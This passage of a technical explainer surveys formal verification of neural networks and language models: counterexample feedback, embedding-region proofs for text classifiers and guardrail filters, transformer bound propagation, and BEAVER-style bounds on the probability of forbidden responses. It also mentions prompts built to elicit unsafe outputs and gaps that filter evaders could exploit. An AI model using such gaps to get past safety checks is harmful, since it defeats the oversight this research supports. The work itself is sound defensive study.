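Both verify-and-retrain loops ended with a certificate, although this isn't guaranteed in general. They changed far more of the controllers' behaviour than ReachECO did, even though the training data included safe actions from the original controller to prevent this. The comparison with the ReLU controllers is less clear, because these were different networks and were safer at the start. Their average change was also no larger than ReachECO's. The fairer comparison is between the two methods that started from cell-based controllers, where ReachECO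 was better on every measure.

None of the controllers retrained without a verifier was safe in every simulated run. A controller that steers a car around obstacles had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible one after three time steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues note that these changes may have fixed real but rare failures, or may have been necessary only because the verifier overestimates the set of states the car can reach.

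The method depends on controllers whose cells can change independently, whereas each weight in an ordinary neural network affects many inputs. The method has also been tried only on systems with few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider larger systems the main remaining challenge.

### Counterexamples in a prompt

People who work with language models often put a counterexample in the prompt and ask the model to try again, instead of training on it. The model's weights stay the same, so the next conversation starts with the same model. If a solver accepts the new answer, the proof covers only that answer, not the model.

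Hall and Eiers tested this with 65 questions about their dialysis machine, each of which described a situation and asked what the machine must do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered, and a solver checked whether the answer followed from the requirements. After a wrong answer, the model had up to five more attempts. Only the feedback differed:

| Feedback after a wrong answer | Correct at first | Correct in the end |
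|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was wrong | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| The requirements it violated | 46.2% | 80.0% |
| The requirements and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% |

The counterexample added 18.5 percentage points, or 12 questions, compared with the requirements alone. A counterexample here is a state of the machine that obeys all the requirements but contradicts the model's answer. It can therefore almost reveal the correct answer, which may explain part of the gain. The solver that supplied the counterexamples also graded the answers, so the figures don't show whether the formal requirements were right.

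Counterexamples also help when they don't reveal the solution so directly. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked language models to work out a hidden regular expression, a pattern that some strings match and others don't. After each guess, a program compared it with the hidden pattern and returned strings that matched one but not the other. On the hardest patterns in two test sets, the success rate rose from 3.2 to 38.1 per cent in one set and from 38.9 to 74.1 per cent in the other.

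Some of that improvement comes from requiring the models to explain their earlier mistakes and letting them revise a guess several times before submitting it. Without these steps, the counterexamples still raised success to 23.8 and 68.5 per cent, which is most of the gain.

Liu and colleagues also found that describing many counterexamples at once works better than giving single ones. For example, the description `S[0-9]#run` covers ten strings that differ only in one digit, all of which the model got wrong for the same reason. On patterns of medium difficulty in the first test set, these descriptions raised success from 47.6 to 85.7 per cent. Similarly, a shop whose agent writes a refund rule could tell it "You approve every large refund between day 50 and day 55" instead of giving it one example from day 52.

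### How many attempts a model needs

A language model that keeps failing could go on trying forever. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) propose a formula for the average number of attempts it needs to succeed. They assume that the model must pass four stages in order: write some code, get it to compile, find the logical statements that a proof about its loops needs, and get a solver to accept the proof. They also assume that every attempt at every stage succeeds with the same probability δ. Each stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ. If δ is 0.5, the model needs eight attempts on average.

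The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the fixed probability. Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 trials in which the average matched the formula and every run succeeded. These trials used no language model. A program drew random numbers from the same probability distribution that the formula assumes, which took about 0.1 seconds of computing time in total. The trials therefore show that the program and the formula agree, but not that language models behave this way. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work and acknowledge that δ may change during a long session.

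The dialysis experiment roughly tests the assumption for a single stage. In the condition where the model was told only that an answer was wrong, it got 35 of the 65 questions right at first and 38 after five further attempts. If each further attempt had had the same chance of success as the first, the final number would have been about 64. In the condition with counterexamples, the model got 30 right at first and 64 in the end, compared with the 63 or so that a fixed chance predicts.

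The assumption therefore fails badly unless the feedback is good. The experiment had the model choose its most likely words, which made it more prone to repeat a mistake than a model with more random output. But a model can also get stuck because it doesn't understand a problem, and then more attempts won't help much.

Differences between tasks cause another error. Suppose δ is 0.8 for half of a company's tasks and 0.1 for the other half. The average δ is 0.45, for which the formula predicts about 9 attempts. The real average is 22.5 attempts, because the hard tasks take 40 each. If some tasks are impossible, for instance because the specification contradicts itself, δ is 0 for those tasks and the model never finishes them. A company that sets its budget with this formula should measure δ separately for each kind of task and still limit the number of attempts.

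### Retraining the language model itself

None of these projects ran the full loop on a language model's weights. Neither Hall and Eiers nor Liu and colleagues changed the weights, and the networks that went through a verify-and-retrain loop were much smaller, such as the ACAS Xu networks, a handwritten-digit classifier, controllers and value functions. Others may have tried the full loop on a language model, and some researchers have trained parts of GPT-2, an early language model, to make them easier to verify.

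Current verifiers can't check a full-sized language model over a whole set of customer messages, so the shop can't yet carry out the first step of the loop on such a model. For now, it can run the loop on its small scoring network and use a rule layer to control payments, since a proof about the rule layer stays valid when the language model's weights change.

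## Drawing a region around text

The refund network takes two numbers, so the shop can describe its inputs as a box. The language model in front of it takes messages, which don't form a box. Bound propagation and branch and bound work on continuous regions, such as every amount between 800 and 801 dollars. Messages are separate points, because there is no word halfway between "refund" and "repayment".

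A language model represents a word or sentence as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and represents each by 768 numbers. A verifier can draw a region in this 768-dimensional space, but almost every point in it belongs to no token. Distances are also harder to interpret than they are for pictures. If every pixel of a photograph changes by one brightness step, the result is still a picture and looks the same. The points close to a sentence's embedding mostly don't represent sentences, and the nearest other sentence may have a different meaning.

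To prove something about text, researchers therefore have to choose a region. They mainly use three constructions, and each excludes some sentences that customers write and includes text that no customer would write.

### Every allowed substitution

The simplest domain is a list of sentences. Suppose the shop starts from the message "I want a refund for my jacket". It allows "need" or "demand" instead of "want", "repayment" instead of "refund" and "coat" instead of "jacket". This gives 3 × 2 × 2, or 12, sentences. Every sentence is made of real words, and running a classifier on all twelve proves how it behaves on the whole domain.

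The number of possible versions of a message grows quickly with the number of replaceable words. A message with ten replaceable words and five options for each has 9,765,625 versions, which is still few enough to run a small classifier on every one. With twenty such words, there are about 95 trillion.

Even a list that long misses most ways of asking for a refund. It doesn't include "Give me my money back", or the original message with a greeting or a typing error. The list can also contain nonsense, because the substitutions ignore context. A thesaurus may list "command" as a synonym for "order", which turns "My order never arrived" into "My command never arrived".

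### A box around paraphrases

Some models produce one embedding for a whole sentence. The shop can collect paraphrases of a request, compute their embeddings, and note the smallest and largest values in each dimension. These limits form a box, which ordinary verifiers can handle.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, e1 and e2, and the shop uses a classifier to recognise refund requests. The classifier computes the score e2 - e1 + 1.5 and labels the message a refund request if the score is positive.

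| Message | e1 | e2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I want a refund | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Please return my money | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Can I have my money back? | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The classifier recognises all three messages. The smallest box around their embeddings runs from 1 to 3 in both directions. The score is lowest, at -0.5, where e1 is 3 and e2 is 1, so the verifier returns this point as a counterexample. The point combines the first number of one message's embedding with the second number of another's, and there may be no message with that embedding.

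This problem gets worse as embeddings gain more dimensions. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and only a few, if any, can be embeddings of collected paraphrases. The box can also be too small. If "Please credit my card" has the embedding (4, 2), it lies outside the box, and a proof for the box doesn't cover it.

### The safeNLP benchmark

The sentence classifiers in the 2026 verification competition come from a benchmark called safeNLP, which uses boxes of this kind. One of its two classifiers recognises questions about whether a chatbot is human, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't. The other recognises medical queries, where a chatbot's bad advice could cause harm. Ladner and colleagues describe how the benchmark's designers built each task:

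1. They took a sentence that the classifier should recognise and produced variants of it. Some variants have changed characters or words, and others are rewrites of the whole sentence by a language model called Vicuna.
2. Sentence-BERT, a transformer that produces one embedding per sentence, turned the variants into vectors. In the benchmark, each vector has 30 numbers.
3. The smallest box around these vectors became the input region.
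4. The verifier has to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box. The classifier is a small network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs.

Of the 1,080 tasks, the two best tools proved 418 and found counterexamples for the other 662, or 61 per cent. This is a poor result for the classifiers, since their training included a search for errors inside such boxes. The counterexamples were also easy to find, since even SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal tool, found all 662, although it proved only 161 of the other tasks.

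But each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, not a sentence. The results don't show in how many of the 662 boxes the classifier fails on something a person could write.

The 418 proofs are limited in a similar way because they cover the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT, which is far larger and does most of the interpretation of the sentence. If Sentence-BERT places a new wording of a question outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to it. If it places an unrelated sentence inside the box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will get that sentence wrong. Switching to a newer embedding model also changes the numbers assigned to each sentence, so the old boxes no longer correspond to the same sentences.

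A proof is meant to give assurance about messages that haven't arrived yet, since the shop can run the classifier on any message it already has. That assurance requires knowing that the embeddings of future messages will fall inside the box.

### Boxes around thousands of prompts

Researchers can measure how often new text falls inside such a box. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) studied guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's prompts and responses for harmful content. They trained three to detect toxic text, one each based on GPT-2, an older model, BERT, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters.

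In each classifier, a transformer turns the prompt into one embedding x. The last step, called the head, computes a weighted sum z = w·x + b and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 that rises with z. Kezins and colleagues verified only the head, so interval bounds gave them the exact lowest score in a box. They also rotated the axes to fit the data, which made the box tighter without changing any score.

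The boxes were built from 9,900 toxic prompts and tested on 100 new toxic prompts and 100 harmless ones. GPT-2's box contained 83 per cent of the new toxic prompts, but its precision was only 56 per cent because it also contained many of the harmless ones. Llama's box had a precision of 89 per cent but contained only 23 per cent of the new toxic prompts. Splitting the prompts into clusters and drawing a box around each raised that share to 28 per cent at best, and precision fell to about 64 per cent.

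Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's low figure to the wide spread of its toxic embeddings. The length of the embeddings probably contributes too. If an embedding were a single number, about one new prompt in 5,000 would fall outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. Llama's embeddings have 4,096 numbers. If these varied independently, about 56 per cent of new prompts would fall outside the range in at least one.

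For all three classifiers, every box contained a counterexample, even when the threshold was low enough for the classifier to catch every toxic prompt in the evaluation set. Kezins and colleagues call the counterexamples safety holes, but they also explain that nobody can convert them back into text. The result proves that the boxes contain points the classifier would let through, but it leaves open whether any toxic prompt maps to one of them.

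They also tried replacing the boxes with a statistical model of the toxic embeddings, built from overlapping bell-shaped distributions. The certificate states how likely a point drawn from this model is to score above the threshold. At the threshold that best balances false positives and false negatives, they report certified coverage of 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. These figures are only reliable if the statistical model describes real prompts well, and someone trying to get past a filter will look for prompts that don't resemble the known ones.

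### A hull for each word

The *convex hull* is a tighter region than a box. It is the smallest region that contains the given points and every straight line between them. For the shop's three messages, it is a triangle with the messages as its corners. The false counterexample at (3, 1) lies outside this triangle, and the lowest score inside the triangle is 0.5, so the classifier passes.

For a classifier that only computes a weighted sum, the lowest score in a hull is always at a corner, so a proof for the hull gives no more information about the collected sentences than running the classifier on each of them. The same would hold for the heads that Kezins and colleagues verified. A network with ReLUs can have its lowest score between the corners, so it needs a verifier.

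*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a region with a separate hull for each token. The embeddings of a token and all its synonyms form the hull, and each position in the sentence can vary independently within its own hull. In the jacket message, "want", "need" and "demand" form a triangle, while "refund" and "repayment" are the ends of a line, as are "jacket" and "coat". The region contains all 12 sentences, but seven points are enough to describe its three hulls. For the message with ten replaceable words, 50 points are enough to enclose all 9.8 million versions.

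The region misses every sentence that the list of substitutions misses. It also has a fixed number of positions, so it excludes sentences with an extra word and synonyms that the model splits into more tokens than the original. It includes "My command never arrived" if the list does, and it adds infinitely many blends that no customer can type, such as a message whose fourth word is 60 per cent "refund" and 40 per cent "repayment". If a network fails only on blends, the verifier can't prove the property for the region, even though the property holds for every sentence on the list.

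### Why attention loosens the bounds

To connect a region of words to a model's final answer, a verifier has to follow the region through the transformer. Three of the transformer's operations make this difficult.

*Attention* lets each token collect information from the others. The model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. To score how much one token should take from another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. When the input varies over a region, both factors of each product vary, so the graph of a product is a curved surface rather than a few flat pieces.

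Verifiers enclose this surface between planes. If a number q from the query lies between ql and qu, and a number k from the key lies between kl and ku, two planes are never below the product:

```
q·k <= ku·q + ql·k - ql·ku
q·k <= kl·q + qu·k - qu·kl
```

If q and k both range from 0 to 1, these upper bounds become q·k ≤ q and q·k ≤ k. At q = 1 and k = 0, the product is 0, but the first plane gives a limit of 1 and the second gives 0. At q = 0 and k = 1, the two limits are swapped. Liu, Zhang and Zhao point out in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) that the leading earlier method always used the first plane. Taking the smaller limit at every point would give a tighter bound, but the result is not a plane, and the number of cases would grow exponentially from layer to layer.

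The method writes the smaller limit with a ReLU. In the example, the smaller of q and k equals q - ReLU(q - k). The verifier can then use the adjustable line α·(q - k) below the ReLU, as it does in ordinary networks, which gives q·k ≤ (1 - α)·q + α·k. A slope α of 0 gives the first plane, a slope of 1 gives the second, and slopes in between give a mixture of the two. A fast version of the method picks one of the planes by a rule, while a slower version searches for the best slopes until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

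Even the best plane leaves an error. At q = k = 0.5, the product is 0.25, but all these mixtures give 0.5. In GPT-2, each attention score is the sum of 64 such products, so the errors add up.

*Softmax* turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1. If the verifier keeps only separate limits for each weight, it loses the information about their sum. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three tokens, whose weights lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Taken separately, these limits allow the first two weights to both be 0.5, so the verifier can't prove that the first token gets the most attention. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token does get the most attention.

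*Layer normalisation* subtracts the average of a token's numbers from each one and divides the results by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on all the numbers at once, and if the verifier can't rule out that it is close to 0, the limits on the result become enormous. However, in a model with 768 numbers per token, the normalised numbers average 0 and their squares add up to 768, so none of them can be larger than about 27.7. This caps the limits, but 27.7 is still loose for numbers whose typical size is 1.

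### How large a model, how large a region

Most transformer verifiers have been tested on small models that classify text. Liu and colleagues used ten models, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, with 140 tasks for each. The models judge whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion, and the region lets the embeddings of selected words move by up to a set distance. Liu and colleagues' bounds were tighter than those of the earlier method on most tasks but took longer to compute. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also obtained tighter bounds by blending existing ones, and the improvement grew with the number of layers.

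GPT-2 is a *decoder-only* transformer, the type behind most chatbots, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) applied certified robustness to this type by relating it to an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. In their 2026 study, Zhang, Huang and colleagues applied a verifier to GPT-2 itself, which has 124 million parameters. Most of their results concern what happens inside single layers, numbered from 0.

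They asked whether the token that receives the most attention stays the same when every number in every token's embedding can change by up to a given radius. Their method writes each quantity as a polynomial in a set of shared terms, so it can represent many products exactly. The table compares it with interval bounds and with CROWN, the linear bound method that alpha-beta-CROWN builds on. The "no change found" column gives the share of cases in which a search found no violation, which is an upper limit on the share any verifier could prove.

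| Model and layer | Numbers per token | Radius | New method | Interval bounds | CROWN | No change found | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer, layer 0 | 8 | 0.02 | 85.0% | 57.5% | 72.5% | 85.0% | under 0.1 s |
| BERT-tiny, layer 1 | 128 | 0.002 | 92.5% | 3.8% | 51.2% | 95.0% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 768 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 768 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 78.1% | 22 s |
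| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 1,024 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 10.7% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 45 min |

In layer 1 of GPT-2, the new method certified 47.9 per cent of cases, simple interval bounds 26.9 per cent and CROWN 0.2 per cent. The comparison with CROWN overstates the progress, because CROWN's treatment of softmax breaks down at this size.

The figures for layer 1 are also not strictly proven. To get past layer 0, Zhang and colleagues replace the earlier layers with a linear approximation plus an error term. They have a proven formula for the error, but it gives a much larger value than sampling does, so they use the sampled estimate multiplied by a safety factor. A search of 450 combinations of inputs and radii on BERT-tiny and GPT-2 found no wrong certificates caused by this method. The figures for layer 0 don't depend on the estimate.

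Zhang and colleagues calculate that a region with a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 extends only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest sentence made by replacing one token. It therefore contains no sentence other than the original. The certificates show that GPT-2's attention is stable against small numerical disturbances, but they don't cover any change of wording.

Such certificates can still help people who study how models work. GPT-2 runs 12 attention calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Earlier research had found that heads 1 and 10 in layer 0 both detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 sentences at a radius of 0.0005. Head 10's main target was certifiably stable in all 60 sentences, but head 1's was stable in only one, so head 1 performs the same function far less reliably.

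Zhang and colleagues also ran all of GPT-2 on 50 inputs at a radius of 0.002. The most likely next token stayed ahead of the 19 closest alternatives throughout the region for 45 inputs. They could certify that it stayed ahead of every other token in the vocabulary for only 20. These figures also depend on the sampled error term.

One experiment on BERT-tiny used a region that does contain other sentences. The region was centred on the average of five paraphrases with the same number of tokens and was large enough to enclose all five. It was up to 3,500 times as wide as the usual region. It also included the mirror image of each paraphrase on the far side of the average, which is unlikely to be a sentence. In the usual small region, both heads in layer 0 passed every test. In the large one, the main target was certifiably stable in 43 to 57 per cent of cases for one head and 0 to 57 per cent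 for the other, depending on the paraphrases.

### Synonyms that change the answer

Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the largest reconstruction error of a *sparse autoencoder* over regions built from synonyms and paraphrases. A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers often use to interpret a language model, because the model's own neurons are hard to read. It turns the model's internal numbers at some layer into a short list of active features with readable labels, then reconstructs the numbers from that list. The labels are informative only if the reconstruction is accurate.

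They ran GPT-2 on reworded sentences, recorded the internal numbers at each layer and drew a hull around those numbers. Ideally, they would have started with the synonym hulls and followed them through GPT-2 to that layer, but they write that verifiers don't yet scale to the full model. The proofs cover the hulls drawn around the recorded numbers, but nothing guarantees that every sentence in the original synonym region ends up inside them. SafeNLP has the same gap, but here it occurs further inside the model.

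The verified errors were substantial in all layers and grew towards the later ones. Attacks also found larger errors in the later layers, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 with the verifier's bounds in the training objective, much like certified training on interval bounds. This reduced the verified error by about 90 per cent, but it improved only the autoencoder and left GPT-2's own weights unchanged.

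Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 throughout the region. Ladner and Althoff suspect GPT-2 itself is the reason. When they replaced a single word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database, the model's next-token prediction changed in 21 per cent of cases.

This finding limits how often any verifier could prove that GPT-2's prediction is the same for all synonyms. If a message has five replaceable words and each replacement independently has a 21 per cent chance of changing the prediction, at least one will change it about 69 per cent of the time. The claim would then be false for most such messages, and a perfect verifier would return a counterexample.

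However, a changed prediction is not always a mistake. A model may reasonably continue "I want a refund for my coat" differently from the same sentence about a jacket. The shop only needs the agent not to approve the refund in either case, which is a weaker requirement than keeping the next word the same and may well be true more often. But this requirement concerns the whole response, so a verifier would have to follow the region through many steps of text generation instead of one.

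Ladner and Althoff propose verifying the full model block by block. A verifier would enclose the outputs of one block in a region and check that this region fits inside the one already verified for the next block. The verified regions must be large enough for this, but at layer 6 of GPT-2 they are still about five times too small. Other groups are working on the same problem, and Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* by Duong, Le and Nguyen (2026), which aims to provide a way to represent regions for large GPT models.

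Until verifiers can cover several messages at once for a full-sized model, the shop is better off treating the 12 wordings of the jacket message as separate prompts and estimating how likely each is to produce a forbidden response.

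## Bounding what a language model may answer to one prompt

The software turns the shop's first wording, "I want a refund for my jacket", into a complete prompt by adding the record of an 800-dollar purchase made 200 days ago. The bounded input domain then contains only this prompt, and only the model's response is random.

The oracle labels every possible response as allowed or forbidden. If μ(s) is the probability of a response s, the probability that the agent complies is:

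```
P = sum of μ(s) over all responses s that the oracle allows
```

The probability of a violation is 1 - P. To compute P exactly, a verifier would have to add up the probabilities of all allowed responses. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can write more than 10^82 different responses of 16 tokens, and this number grows exponentially with response length. Almost all are extremely unlikely, but their combined probability can still matter. BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, therefore computes a lower and an upper bound on P.

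### Likeliest responses first

BEAVER arranges the responses in a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. A leaf is unresolved until its response is finished and the oracle has labelled it.

1. Start with the root, which has probability 1. The bounds on P are 0 and 1.
2. Pick the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
3. If its response is unfinished, run the model on it once and add a leaf for every possible next token, including the token that ends the response.
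4. If its response is finished, apply the oracle. Add the probability of an allowed response to the lower bound, or subtract the probability of a forbidden one from the upper bound.
5. Go back to step 2, unless every unresolved leaf has a probability of at most ε, a tolerance chosen beforehand, or the budget of model runs is used up.

Suppose the refund agent's response has a 0.7 probability of beginning with "Denied" and then a 0.95 probability of ending there. It has a 0.2 probability of beginning with "Approved", which violates the rule, and then a 0.9 probability of ending there.

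| Leaf picked | Probability | Result | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 1 | "Denied" 0.7, "Approved" 0.2, all others 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
| "Denied", unfinished | 0.7 | ends 0.665, continues 0.035 | 0 to 1 |
| "Denied", finished | 0.665 | allowed | 0.665 to 1 |
| "Approved", unfinished | 0.2 | ends 0.18, continues 0.02 | 0.665 to 1 |
| "Approved", finished | 0.18 | forbidden | 0.665 to 0.82 |

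After three runs of the model, the probability of compliance lies between 0.665 and 0.82. The gap of 0.155 is the total probability of the unresolved leaves: 0.1 for other first words, 0.035 for longer responses that begin with "Denied" and 0.02 for longer ones that begin with "Approved".

The bounds hold at every stage, whatever order the verifier uses. Each finished response either already has a label or lies below exactly one unresolved leaf, and the probabilities of the responses below a leaf add up to that leaf's probability. The lower bound treats all unlabeled responses as forbidden and the upper bound treats them all as allowed, so the true value lies between the two.

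The order in which a verifier extends unfinished responses affects only the number of model runs. A longer response is never more probable than its beginning, so to resolve every response with probability above ε, a verifier has to run the model on every unfinished response above that threshold. BEAVER runs it on exactly these, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that builds the tree one run at a time can reach the same tolerance with fewer runs.

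The final interval can be wider than the tolerance, because many small leaves can add up. In a worked example by Wadhwa and colleagues, a tolerance of 0.08 gives an interval 0.33 wide.

The verifier can reject an unfinished response and all its continuations at once if no later text can undo a violation. A payment call is an example, since the money is gone whatever the agent writes next. If the shop's oracle rejected every response that begins with "Approved", the upper bound would fall to 0.8 after the first run. This shortcut would be wrong for an oracle that accepts "Approved? I'm afraid not."

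### How many prompts BEAVER could certify

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts for each task. In the privacy task, the prompt contains five names with email addresses and a request for a sixth address, and a response is forbidden if it contains any of 3,294 real addresses from Enron's published emails. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. In the toxicity task, it finishes a provocative sentence. Every prompt also contains instructions designed to elicit unsafe responses.

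They call a prompt safe if the model complies with a probability of at least 0.9, and risky otherwise. If 0.9 lies between the bounds, the prompt is undecided and counts as open. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
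| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER certified 43 per cent of the privacy cases as safe, but only 14 per cent of the code cases and 15 per cent of the toxicity cases. Many of the others are risky, but BEAVER left nearly half of the code cases undecided.

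A safe verdict is harder to reach than a risky one. BEAVER can judge a prompt risky once it finds forbidden responses with a combined probability of just over 10 per cent, but to judge it safe, it has to find allowed responses that add up to 90 per cent, and a model can phrase a harmless answer in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this with a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 301 runs on toxicity prompts, the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify only one of the answers as safe because the refusals were spread over too many wordings.

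BEAVER's main baseline was a verifier that draws whole responses at random. This verifier updates its bounds by the exact probability of each new response, so they are also sound, but drawing the same response again doesn't narrow them. On toxicity, BEAVER certified that 7.6 times as many prompts were risky, with less than a quarter of the model runs. On code, it certified 1.2 times as many, and on privacy, the counts differed by at most one prompt per model. Part of the gain on toxicity probably comes from BEAVER's ability to reject all responses that share a toxic opening at once, rather than from the order of its search. The baseline can only subtract the probability of one complete response at a time.

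With more computation, more prompts can be classified as safe or risky. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of safe prompts from 24 to 93, but the model runs per prompt rose from about 220 to 6,100. The way the software picks tokens has an even larger effect. The main results use the model's raw probabilities, but many deployed systems favour likely tokens and discard unlikely ones. With one such setting, the number of safe code prompts for Qwen3-4B rose from 53 to 189, and only nine prompts remained unclassified. When the software always picked the most likely token, there was only one response to check per prompt, and 215 prompts were safe and 85 risky.

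A safe verdict is weak assurance for the shop, since it allows a forbidden approval one time in ten. The shop could require a compliance probability of 0.999 instead, but BEAVER could not verify that for a typical prompt with the settings used in these tests. To save time, it skips the least likely tokens and counts their probability as unresolved. On code, this alone leaves 2.4 per cent of the probability unresolved on average.

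The responses were also limited to 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others. BEAVER treats a response that reaches the limit as finished, so it would miss a payment call that starts at the 33rd token. Repeated runs with the same settings disagreed on three to six of the 300 verdicts per task because the computed token probabilities vary slightly between runs.

### Bounds on harm alone

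A verifier can search directly for harmful responses instead of exploring the most likely ones. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree, using a score that combines how likely an unfinished response is with how closely the model's internal activations resemble those it produces for harmful answers. The probabilities of all the harmful responses found add up to a sound lower bound on the probability of harm. If the score guides the search poorly, the bound is weaker but still sound.

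A lower bound on the probability of a violation can't prove that a prompt is safe. In the refund example, it would show that the probability is at least 0.18, but the true value could be as high as 1. If the search found no violations, the bound would be 0, which holds for any prompt. To get an upper bound, a verifier must also add up the probabilities of allowed responses. For example, BEAVER's 0.665 for "Denied" means that the probability of a violation is at most 0.335.

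With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, Nazeri and colleagues often found harmful responses where random sampling found none. When they asked a small Llama model for bomb ingredients at the standard randomness setting, the bound on the probability of a harmful response was about 4 in 10 million. For another model at a less random setting, it was 4 × 10^-34, which has no practical meaning because nobody will ever see a response that rare. A model gives every token some probability unless the software removes unlikely tokens, so a harm probability above zero is expected and only its size is informative.

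When harm was common, sampling gave a far higher lower bound on its probability than the tree search did. In one test, sampling showed with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of harm was at least 2.4 per cent, while the tree search proved only that it was at least 4 in a billion.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on two models, using 50 prompts per task. Their version certified 12 code prompts as risky for one model and 13 for the other, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. For toxicity prompts, the counts were 6 and 20, against 8 and 47 for BEAVER. As expected, their version certified no prompts as safe.

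### What sampling can establish

The shop could also draw responses from the model and count the violations. The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, a standard statistical method from 1934, turns the count into a range for the true probability. At 95 per cent confidence, the method produces a range that contains the true value in at least 95 per cent of repetitions. If none of n responses is a violation, the upper end of the range is:

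```
1 - 0.025^(1/n)
```

For 300 clean responses, this is about 1.2 per cent. To get below one in a thousand, the shop needs about 3,700 clean responses.

Sampling can work better than a sound bound for showing that a prompt is safe. If 36 responses are all clean, the shop can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the model complies at least 90 per cent of the time. With responses of up to 32 tokens, this takes at most 1,152 model runs, about as many as BEAVER used per code prompt. The number of samples needed does not depend on how many ways the model can phrase a refusal. Sampling also works when a commercial interface hides the token probabilities, which BEAVER needs.

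In return, the shop has to accept that each upper limit has up to a 2.5 per cent chance of being too low. Over 300 prompts, seven or eight limits could be wrong, with no way to tell which. Unlike BEAVER, whose bounds are valid whenever it stops, sampling also requires the shop to fix the number of responses in advance. The stated confidence no longer holds if the shop keeps sampling until the result looks good.

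Small samples can miss rare harmful responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of the requests. Some of this increase may be due to errors by the model that judged the responses. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses on average, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000.

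Angell and colleagues also reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal numbers so that it produces harmful responses more often, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful response with probability 0.2 and the original with probability 0.0002, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a response. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The estimates are right on average, but they are not bounds, because a single estimate can be far too low if the altered model rarely produces the kind of harm that the original does.

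### Model checking a response

*Probabilistic model checking* is an older technique for systems that move randomly from state to state. When it is applied to a language model, each state is an unfinished response, and the model's token probabilities set the chance of moving to each possible next state. The user writes a query in a probabilistic temporal logic, for example to find the probability that the response eventually contains a gendered word.

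Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the most likely tokens at each step. In one test, Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" by five tokens. At each step, they kept tokens until these covered 80 per cent of the probability or numbered 15. This still produced about 255,000 states, and the calculation took more than 13 hours. The calculated probability was 3.65 per cent for text that leans male and 0.30 per cent for text that leans female.

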